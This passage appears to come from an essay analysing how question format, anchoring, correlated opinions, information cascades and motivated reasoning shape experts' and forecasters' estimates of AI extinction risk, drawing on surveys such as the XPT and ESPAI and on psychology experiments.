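AI experts have plenty of the second kind of knowledge. They can argue that one system is more dangerous than another, or that slower development would be safer. They have very little of the first kind, because there is no set of known probabilities of AI catastrophe to learn from. If Smith and Windschitl are right, expertise in AI may do little to protect experts from anchors when they estimate a probability. Familiarity with other small probabilities might help more.

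### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The most striking evidence about extinction estimates comes from people with no special expertise. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the XPT, in which experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. It first asked them for percentages, and their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

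The institute then asked the same people a different version of the question. It first showed them ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Reduction |
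|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The median respondent who had given AI a 1 in 50 chance of ending humanity now thought this was less likely than a particular baby growing up to be president.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suspects that people who want to give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. As an example, he recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a New York Times podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%.

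The experiment showed people examples of rare events and also had them answer in odds instead of percentages, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The examples might have acted as anchors. The odds format might have lowered the answers by itself, since people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and lightning, and percentages used for elections and rain. The odds question also came second, and some respondents may have taken being asked again as a sign that their first answer was too high.

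Separating the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples would take at least four randomly assigned groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see examples of rare events. A fifth group could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test whether any list of examples lowers the answers or only a list that includes probabilities as low as 1 in 10 million.

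Experiments on everyday hazards suggest that both the answer format and the examples shown affect people's estimates. Estimates of unlikely hazards depended strongly on whether people answered as "1 in X" or "X in 100,000", and showing them the probabilities of comparable risks didn't remove the difference. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but changed estimates of more common ones less.

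Format also affects how dangerous a given probability feels. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20 people". If so, someone with a fixed sense of danger would choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. This effect seems far too weak to explain a 600,000-fold drop by itself. The same paper advises against comparing risks through "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which is how the institute presented its examples. But it also notes that frequencies can be easier to use than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

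Alternatively, respondents may have been choosing a position on the list. When the institute removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people gave the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction belonged with the least likely events listed. Karger says he is unsure how to interpret their answers.

Surveys about ordinary behaviour show something similar. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked Germans how much television they watched each day. In the group whose top option was "more than 2½ hours", 16% chose it. In the group whose options started at "up to 2½ hours" and went much higher, 37.5% reported watching more than 2½ hours. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was typical and placed themselves around it. Experts given a list of probabilities that runs to 1 in 10 million could likewise infer that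 sensible answers are often very small.

The lower answers are not necessarily better. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million. The graduates' second answer, 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes, is far below this estimate for a single well-studied cause. So the new question probably pushed many of their answers too low, even if 5% had been too high. Someone who can answer either 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on the form of the question, probably has no settled probability for the survey to measure.

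### Asking AI researchers the same thing twice

No survey of AI researchers has included anything so drastic, but AI Impacts has given random groups of them different versions of the same question since the first ESPAI in 2016. Most of these questions are about when AI will reach some level of ability. In the "fixed-years" version, researchers see three future dates and give the probability that AI will have reached that level by each. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, they see 10%, 50% and 90% and name the year by which AI will have reached that level with each probability.

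The two versions ask about the same curve, the probability of success by each year, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance by 2050 should say so either way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round, found that respondents did not treat the versions as equivalent in any of the forecasting questions or in the pilot studies.

The gap was still there in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers put a 50% chance 34 years away in the fixed-years version and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported that the fixed-probabilities version also produced timelines 57% shorter in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. When they analysed demographic details and features of the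 survey together, only the version of the question significantly predicted a researcher's timeline.

These gaps matter for AI risk because a catastrophe by 2100 requires sufficiently capable AI to arrive before then. Two experts who agree about everything else may reach different risk estimates if they reason from arrival dates they gave in different question formats.

Anchoring could account for part of the gap. In the fixed-years version, respondents see dates up to 50 years away, which may push their own expectations later. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people can also anchor on something they supply themselves. They asked one group for values they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of being above the truth, for quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds. If both groups had held the same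 beliefs and reported them consistently, the second group would have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people started near even odds and didn't move far enough away.

This kind of anchoring would make fixed-years answers less extreme, raising the probabilities for early dates and lowering them for late ones. It would not obviously move the 50% date, so it can't easily explain why that date was twice as far away. It could matter more for extinction questions, because someone who starts near 50% and adjusts too little would give an unlikely catastrophe too high a probability.

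The gap may also arise because the two versions allow different answers. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every task better can express that in the fixed-years version by giving no probability above 80%. In the fixed-probabilities version, she still has to name a year for 90%. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues suggest in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) that the lack of a "never" option may produce dates that are too early.

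In one survey, 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public estimated when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel from a point of view of their own. One version of the question asked for the chance of this by a given year, and the other asked for the year by which it would reach a given chance. Once the answers were converted to curves, there was no significant difference between the two versions. The raw answers still didn't match perfectly. The median researcher gave a 70% chance by 2100 in the first version, while the median year for a 90% chance in the second was also 2100. Even so, the large gap in ESPAI does not appear on every question about AI.

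A larger gap in ESPAI, between questions about tasks and questions about occupations, has less to do with numbers. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to perform every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the question about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two previous surveys had shown the same pattern. Grace and colleagues call it surprising, because occupations are made up of tasks, and they do not know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought that automating a job meant employers actually using the machines.

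Anchoring might still contribute, because people in the occupations group first estimated when machines could do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Giving a late date for surgeons could make the final answer later, but so could the useful reminder that some jobs are hard to automate.

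### Different wordings of the extinction question

The 2023 survey also gave each respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction. Most respondents had separately divided 100% between possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
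| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, if machines surpass humans at every task | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

The third question describes a narrower event than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, since people might also use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. The mean answer to the third question should therefore have been the same or lower, but it was 3.2 points higher. The standard error of that difference, based on the sample sizes and the spread of the answers, is about 1.2 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents, found a gap in the same direction.

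The answers probably differ because "inability to control" gives respondents an explanation of how the catastrophe would happen, as the Soviet invasion of Poland did for the professional analysts in Yudkowsky's example. Anchoring cannot explain the difference, because neither wording contains a number. It isn't a framing effect in the strict sense either, because the two questions are not logically equivalent.

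Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points. Either most researchers expect any such catastrophe to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

The fourth question produced the lowest mean, although "extremely bad" covers extinction and perhaps other disasters, and respondents had to assume that the necessary AI would exist. The response options may partly explain this. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people lean towards dividing probability evenly between the categories they are shown. An even split gives each option 20% with five categories and 50% with yes or no, so this tendency would raise a low estimate less in the five-category question. However, AI Impacts did not assign these two formats at random, and people may have read "extremely bad" differently from "extinction".

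A percentage box also lets people write 50% when they mean "I have no idea", a habit that Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) described in *Fifty–Fifty=50%?*. If a tenth of respondents did this, their answers would contribute 5 points to the mean. They would have much less effect on the median, which is a good reason to prefer the median when the answers are this spread out.

Some wording changes made no detectable difference. For instance, adding another example to the definition of AI safety research did not significantly change how highly respondents thought society should prioritise it. The extinction answers also varied less than those in the graduates' survey, with the highest mean only about twice the lowest. But the extinction questions all asked for percentages, and none gave examples of rare events.

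### Would experts move as far as the public?

Grace and colleagues accept that examples of rare events might lower their respondents' estimates somewhat, but they think expertise and quantitative training might limit the effect. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, and infer that further reflection on examples would be unlikely to lower estimates radically.

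This inference is fairly weak. Researchers who already believe the risk is high have more reason to spend time thinking about it, so the pattern may reflect who becomes interested rather than how thinking changes an estimate. Thinking about AI is also different from thinking about small probabilities, and a researcher could spend years thinking about AI without considering whether she means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

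A better argument for stability is that many experts already have a number in mind. Someone who has publicly put the risk at 10% is likely to write "1 in 10" when asked for odds. Superforecasters also have a lot of practice distinguishing small probabilities, and their XPT median for AI extinction was already below 1%. I expect both groups to move less than the graduates did, but their answers could be stable without being accurate. If an expert first settled on 10% in a conversation where everyone used percentages, giving the same answer in another format is evidence only that she remembers it.

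The effect could be far smaller in experts and still matter. If it were a hundred times weaker than in the public, it would still reduce estimates 6,000-fold, turning an expert's 3% into 1 in 200,000. If it only halved that estimate, it would be no larger than the other wording differences in ESPAI. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

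The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for further study. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that tests different ways of asking about unlikely events whose frequencies are known. For example, people might estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee sting, with or without a list of other causes of death for comparison. Researchers can then check which version produces estimates closer to the official figures.

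Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts, though Karger cautioned that this might not hold up. He added that nobody yet knows whether a quick guess at a very small probability is better or worse than a considered one. A format that works for estimating the risk of dying from a bee sting might fail for AI, where experts have no death records and disagree about whether the probability is small.

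## Do AI-risk experts anchor on one another's numbers?

Most AI experts have seen other experts' estimates of the risk before they give their own. A researcher filling in a survey may know that Toby Ord put the risk at 10% in *The Precipice*, that the last survey's median was 5%, and that a colleague says 20%. If her answer is close to these numbers, she may have anchored on them or learned from them.

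Suppose an expert puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1%, then raises her estimate when a colleague says 10%, because he may know something she doesn't. If he then tells her that he took his number from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which she had already taken into account, she should return to 1%. If her estimate stays higher, she has anchored on his number.

People often fail to make this kind of correction. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number from several reports that partly repeated the same information. Participants knew how the reports overlapped, but many still treated them as independent. An AI researcher who hears a 5% risk estimate from four colleagues could make the same mistake if all four got it from one report.

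### How much are twenty opinions worth?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information overlapping opinions contain. Suppose *n* experts make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the experts' average is then

(σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

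The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Experts | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,580 (the newest ESPAI) | 1,580 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ, any number of experts provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding another 1,560 makes almost no difference.

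Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI risk, because nobody can measure the experts' errors. It could be high even if no expert ever saw another's estimate, since people who read the same papers can make the same mistake. It could also be high if the estimates vary widely, since estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred can still nearly all be too high, or nearly all too low.

### How a crowd can end up following two people

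Experts can also lose information by watching each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how, and *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the idea into a game. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held one "a" and two "b" balls. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six students then took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and guess out loud which urn it came from, earning $2 if they were right.

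A cascade can develop like this:

1. The first student draws "a" and guesses urn A, so everyone can tell what she drew.
2. The second student also draws "a" and guesses urn A.
3. The third student draws "b". She infers that the first two drew "a", so the evidence is two balls against one, and the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of urn A. She guesses A, against her own ball.
4. The fourth student has heard three guesses of A, but the third student would have guessed A whatever she drew. He therefore has the same information as she had, and he guesses A too.

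Everyone after that does the same, so their guesses add no new information. Each student is being rational, but the group can still be wrong. If the game went on long enough, and students trusted their own ball whenever the evidence was tied, one cascade in five would settle on the wrong urn. If 21 students pooled their draws instead, most of the draws would favor the wrong urn only about 6% of the time. In one version of the experiment, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where the draws made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

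AI-risk estimates should be less prone to cascades, because they are numbers rather than yes-or-no choices. If the third student had said "67% for urn A", the others could have worked out that she drew "b", since she would have said 89% after drawing "a". But experts usually round. An expert whose own evidence would move her from 5% to 6% will probably still write 5%, so nobody who hears her estimate will know that she had evidence of her own. Cascades could form more easily over yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign a public statement about extinction. Experts may also go along with the majority to protect their reputations, even when they privately disagree.

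### What happens when people see each other's estimates

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's numerical estimates affects one's own. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and let them revise each answer several times. Between rounds, some students saw the others' estimates, some saw only the average, and some saw neither. Seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of answers without making the group's average much more accurate. It also made people more confident.

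This result is a problem for anyone who treats agreement among experts as a sign that they are right. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also became more confident. People whose estimates rose more tended to gain more confidence, but nobody can check whether their estimates became more accurate.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that social influence can make a group's estimates more accurate. They had groups of 40 people estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. When each person saw the answers of four others, the group's average improved, because people with worse first guesses tended to revise them more. When everyone saw the same central person's answer, the average moved towards that answer, which helped only if the answer was on the same side of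 the average as the truth.

AI risk resembles the second arrangement in one respect, since almost everyone in the field knows the same few estimates, such as Ord's. The improvement in the first arrangement also depended on inaccurate people being more willing to change their minds. People may have some sense of whether they are good at guessing calories, but it is much less clear that an AI expert with a bad estimate of extinction risk would sense that it was bad.

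Other experiments suggest that people give each other's opinions too little weight. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimates, and revised their own. They moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice, and would have been more accurate if they had moved further. This is probably because people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for someone else's.

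In a typical anchoring experiment, people see the number before they have an opinion, whereas in these advice experiments they see it afterwards, so the two sets of results need not contradict each other. An expert who reads Ord's 10% before she has thought about the question may therefore stay too close to it, while one who settled on 0.1% years ago may give it too little weight.

XPT participants could read earlier estimates in the questions' background material before making any forecast, and they saw other participants' views later. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type (experts or superforecasters), then in mixed groups, and finally saw what other groups had said. If order matters as much as these experiments suggest, the earlier estimates were more likely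 to influence participants than the months of discussion, which changed few minds.

### The estimates shown to XPT participants

After the institute published the results, one critic commenting online counted seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The median AI expert in the tournament then gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The critic suspects that the experts were subconsciously afraid to stray far from the listed numbers and that the superforecasters were less influenced by them.

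Sources disagree about the lowest number. A later post by the institute and Rose Hadshar attributes an estimate of 0.0005% to James Fodor, who reviewed Ord's book sceptically. In his *Critical review of The Precipice*, Fodor multiplies 0.5 by 0.1 three times and gets 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.05%. The post seems to have added a percent sign to the probability 0.0005.

Some participants agree that the list mattered. One, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought that many people had treated Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to seem even crazier by going above it. Another recalled that some had deferred to the literature or to their group's average, and that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and put in their own numbers. A biology expert said he had gone along with everyone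 else's AI predictions because he had little to add.

The biologist's deference was sensible, but his answer gave the tournament no new information about AI. The first participant partly describes not wanting to look crazy, which isn't anchoring. But if he is right, the list kept some estimates down, whereas critics of high estimates usually assume that famous numbers push estimates up. These accounts are memories from a few people who chose to comment online, and anchoring is hard to notice in oneself, as it was for the estate agents in Tucson.

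The individual answers are better evidence. An analysis of the published data found that, apart from two much lower answers, the 29 AI experts' answers to the extinction question were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. If the list had strongly influenced them, their answers should have clustered near 5%. Some experts may still have moved towards 5% from estimates even further away.

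Their answers for 2030 were far more scattered, spanning about ten orders of magnitude. This would fit anchoring, because the identifiable earlier estimates were for 2070 or later and so gave people less to go on for 2030. But the answers could also have scattered without anchoring, since experts who all think something is extremely unlikely may not care much whether they write 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

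### Where the famous numbers came from

The earlier estimates may depend on one another. One of the 5% figures comes from a survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as did Ord when he wrote *The Precipice*. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and used the same definition of existential catastrophe as Ord. These people had read many of the same things and probably influenced each other.

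The published reasoning of Ord, Carlsmith and Fodor doesn't suggest that they simply copied each other's numbers. Ord gives a rough account of his figure for AI, although Fodor complains that Ord never explains how he derived his estimates. Ord started from the view among experts that there is about an even chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task this century. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%). The first is the chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build sufficiently advanced AI by 2070, and the other five cover what would have to happen for it to cause an existential catastrophe. Fodor used four steps and thought the first, AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything, was about as likely as not.

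| Estimate | Chance of sufficiently advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, within 100 years | About 50% | About 20% (implied) | 10% |
| Carlsmith, by 2070 | 65% | About 8% | About 5% |
| Fodor, within 100 years | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

All three give similar estimates of whether advanced AI will arrive, but their estimates of what happens next differ by a factor of 200. If they share an error, it could easily be in the first column, where Ord relied on surveys of AI researchers. Fodor thinks those researchers have no special skill at predicting when AI will overtake humans, but his number for that step is the same as Ord's.

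Fodor's estimate also shows that one estimate can depend on another without being close to it. He gave his numbers mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord, and warned readers not to take them very seriously. He took "unlikely" to mean 10%. If he had chosen 20%, his total would have been 0.4%, which is eight times higher and almost the same as the superforecasters' median.

People who rely on a published estimate may also keep using it after its author has revised it. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives that as his final figure. Hadshar's table still lists his estimate as 5%.

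Ord and Carlsmith can't be the original source of the 5% that many AI researchers give. In 2016, four years before Ord's book, the median answer in the first ESPAI was already 5% for an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

### Other reasons for giving similar answers

People answering in percentages usually choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10% over 4% or 7%, so experts with fairly different beliefs can all write 5%. Carlsmith, for example, multiplied six probabilities to get 5.1% and reported about 5%. Rounding makes four identical figures in a list of seven weaker evidence of anchoring.

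Splitting the question into steps could also produce similar overall estimates. If someone puts each of Carlsmith's six steps at 50%, the overall estimate is 1.6%. At 60% it is 4.7%, and at 70% it is 11.8%. People who avoid extreme answers at every step will often get an overall estimate near 5%, whatever they have read. The participant who remembered his group copying Carlsmith suspected this was happening.

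However, Carlsmith's steps don't force people to agree. Several reviewers read his report, including his probabilities, and then filled in their own. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares at more than 77%. Carlsmith's numbers may still have influenced them, but any influence was small compared with their disagreement.

Experts may also agree because the same arguments persuaded them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Perhaps good arguments persuaded the others to worry, but anyone who reads about AI safety will also come across other people's estimates. And as with the ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risk, these experts may have learned about AI safety because they were already worried.

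The XPT results suggest that some people are more worried about catastrophic risks in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Anchoring on a list of AI estimates can't easily explain that pattern. Anchoring on *The Precipice* might, because the book gives high estimates for several risks and some participants had presumably read it. A general tendency to expect disaster would also explain it.

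The biggest problem for the critic's theory is that the superforecasters had the same list as the experts, yet their median was about an eighth of the experts'. A list that pulls everyone towards 5% should bring the two groups closer together, so it can't be what drove them apart. It may even have narrowed the gap. For example, a superforecaster who would otherwise have said 0.03%, but moved halfway to 5% on a logarithmic scale, would have answered 0.39%.

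The critic could reply that superforecasters are harder to anchor, which is plausible because they have more practice with small probabilities. On that view, the experts would have given a number much lower than 3% if they hadn't seen the list. The tournament can't test this because it had no group of experts who answered without seeing the list.

Superforecasters may not be independent of each other either. Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The 88 answers to the question about AI extinction could therefore amount to far fewer than 88 independent forecasts, just as the experts' answers could amount to fewer than 29.

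Forecasters in another small group, Samotsvety, gave very different answers. According to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 of its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, while the XPT superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because AI could take over without killing that many people, but this probably doesn't explain all of the twelvefold difference. Some of it might come from which other forecasters people talk to.

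Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other people's forecasts. If these participants gave any weight to what they thought others believed, they were deferring to forecasts higher than the ones others had made.

There is a strong case that AI-risk experts' estimates are not independent, but little to suggest that the experts anchored on a particular list of numbers. It isn't even clear whether the list would have raised or lowered the average estimate.

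### How to find out

An experiment could separate anchoring from reasonable deference without deceiving anyone. Researchers would give all the experts the same summary of the arguments and randomly assign each expert to one of three groups. One group would see only high real estimates, such as Ord's 10% and the 25% median from the summit on existential security. Another would see only low ones, such as Fodor's 0.05% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The third would see none. Everyone would give an estimate, then see both sets of estimates and have a chance to revise their own.

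If the high group's first answers were higher than the low group's, that could be anchoring or sensible deference, because other people's estimates carry some information. The revised answers would better distinguish the two, because everyone would have the same information by then. Experts who were only deferring should then give similar answers on average, whichever numbers they saw first. If the high group's answers were still higher, the order of the numbers would have had an effect that their content couldn't justify. The third group would show whether experts who commit to their own number first then give too little weight to everyone else's.

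The experiment would need more experts than the XPT had. If experts' answers typically vary by a factor of ten in either direction, detecting a threefold difference between two groups would take about 70 people per group, and detecting a twofold difference would take nearly 180 per group. ESPAI has enough respondents to detect either difference, and it already randomly assigns them different versions of its questions. Running the same experiment on superforecasters would test the critic's other claim, that superforecasters are harder to anchor than the experts.

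## Do careers and money bend professional judgement?

An auditor who rejects a client's accounts may lose the client, and an analyst who tells investors to sell may anger a company that brings business to the analyst's bank. Professions like these are useful for studying how careers affect judgement because researchers can check people's conclusions against the facts, or against what others concluded from the same documents, which they can't do with estimates of AI risk.

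A professional's opinion may suit her employer because of motivated reasoning, strategic reporting or selection into the job. Her advice will lean the same way in all three cases, but only motivated reasoning is a fault in her thinking.

### Believing what one can justify

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and accept it only if they find enough to persuade, as they see it, an impartial observer. A student who wants to think he will do well may remember more of his successes than his failures, and may invent a theory about why his personality suits academic work. He doesn't notice that he searched only part of his memory, or that he could have built the opposite case from the rest. But if the evidence that he will do badly is strong enough, he accepts that conclusion.

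If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning should be stronger where a sensible person could defend several answers than where the facts are clear. Few questions leave more room for it than how likely AI is to cause extinction.

Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who only wanted to be accurate, for instance because they expected to have to justify their judgements. They thought more carefully and were less prone to anchoring and other biases. But telling people they would have to justify their judgements made no difference if they had already seen the evidence. This suggests that motives have much of their effect while people are taking in the evidence.

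### Could prior beliefs explain it all?

In the 1970s, critics argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motivation. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believe, whether or not they want them to be true.

Suppose two doctors read a trial which reports that a drug works. Before reading it, one thought there was a 90% chance that the drug worked, and the other thought there was a 10% chance. Both think there is a 50% chance that the trial is sound. If it is sound, its result is correct, and if not, its result is a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the first doctor should now think the trial is 64% likely to be sound, and the second should think it is 17% likely. Different prior beliefs can therefore lead them to rate the same study very differently, even if neither wanted a particular result.

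*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) raises this objection to newer research. Researchers usually vary at random whether a piece of evidence favours the left or the right, then see how supporters of each side rate it. They don't randomly assign the participants' politics, and left-wing and right-wing people differ in their beliefs as well as their wishes, so the design can't show which of the two affected the ratings.

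The objection also applies to the finding known as motivated numeracy. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues (2017) asked about 1,100 Americans to interpret a small table of results. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream. But when the same numbers were about gun control, skill helped mostly if the correct answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate partisans disagreed the most. However, a numerate person who gets a surprising answer has good reason to check it again, whatever she wants to be true. Attempts to repeat the result have also been mixed, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US sample. There is therefore little basis for claiming that clever experts are especially prone to fooling themselves.

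To get round the problem, researchers have to assign the motive at random. Nobody then chooses a side because they already agree with it, so people on the two sides start with the same beliefs on average. Paying people for accurate answers given in private also gives them a reason to say what they really think.

### Giving people a side

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this with a lawsuit in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read the same documents about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each student predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for being close, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. Half of the pairs learned their sides before reading the documents, and half afterwards.

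When the students learned their sides before reading the documents, the motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. The gap was about $7,000 when they learned them afterwards. Among pairs who knew their sides beforehand, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Everyone had the same facts and the same reasons to bargain, so reading the documents with a side in mind must have made the difference. This fits Kunda's evidence on timing. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

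The original estimate of the effect was probably too large. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found smaller effects. The effect on predictions of the judge's award was 0.39 standard deviations, down from 0.93 in the original, and the effect on what students considered a fair settlement was 0.65, down from 1.09.

Students in mock lawsuits might behave differently from people who argue often and care about winning. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments, where organisers assign sides at random. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual claims were true, such as that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen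 area. They also estimated the probability that their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion, a result that didn't depend on their own skill. They could win money for accurate answers.

After 15 minutes on one side, debaters gave probabilities about 7 points more favourable to their side's factual claims than their opponents did. Their confidence about the other debates differed by about 6 points. An hour of debate taught them more opposing arguments, but the gap in factual beliefs was still about 5 points afterwards, and most of it remained the next day. There was only weak evidence that their values changed too. Before speaking, they did not donate significantly more to charities that favoured their side.

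More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts as less experienced ones, but just as much when predicting which side would win in other debates. The tournament judges, who had no side, predicted the bias well, though they overestimated it for the facts. So a bias can persist in a profession even when people in it know about it.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that the bias came partly from debaters spending more effort on arguments for their own side and then not allowing for this when they judged the facts. Availability could produce this effect even in someone with no wish to be right. Because the debaters were assigned sides at random, we can tell that the side changed their beliefs, but not how much of the change came from wanting to win and how much from hearing mostly one set of arguments. The distinction may not matter much to someone relying on a professional's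 advice, since careers usually bring both.

The prospect of persuading others can by itself bend people's judgement. In *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele describe an experiment in which people bet on how well they had done in an intellectual test. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became about 6 points more confident. This kind of self-deception may be rewarded, since more confident people were more persuasive in that experiment, and debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher.

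### Auditors and hired advisers

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five difficult accounting cases that the rules did not settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. Years of experience made no difference.

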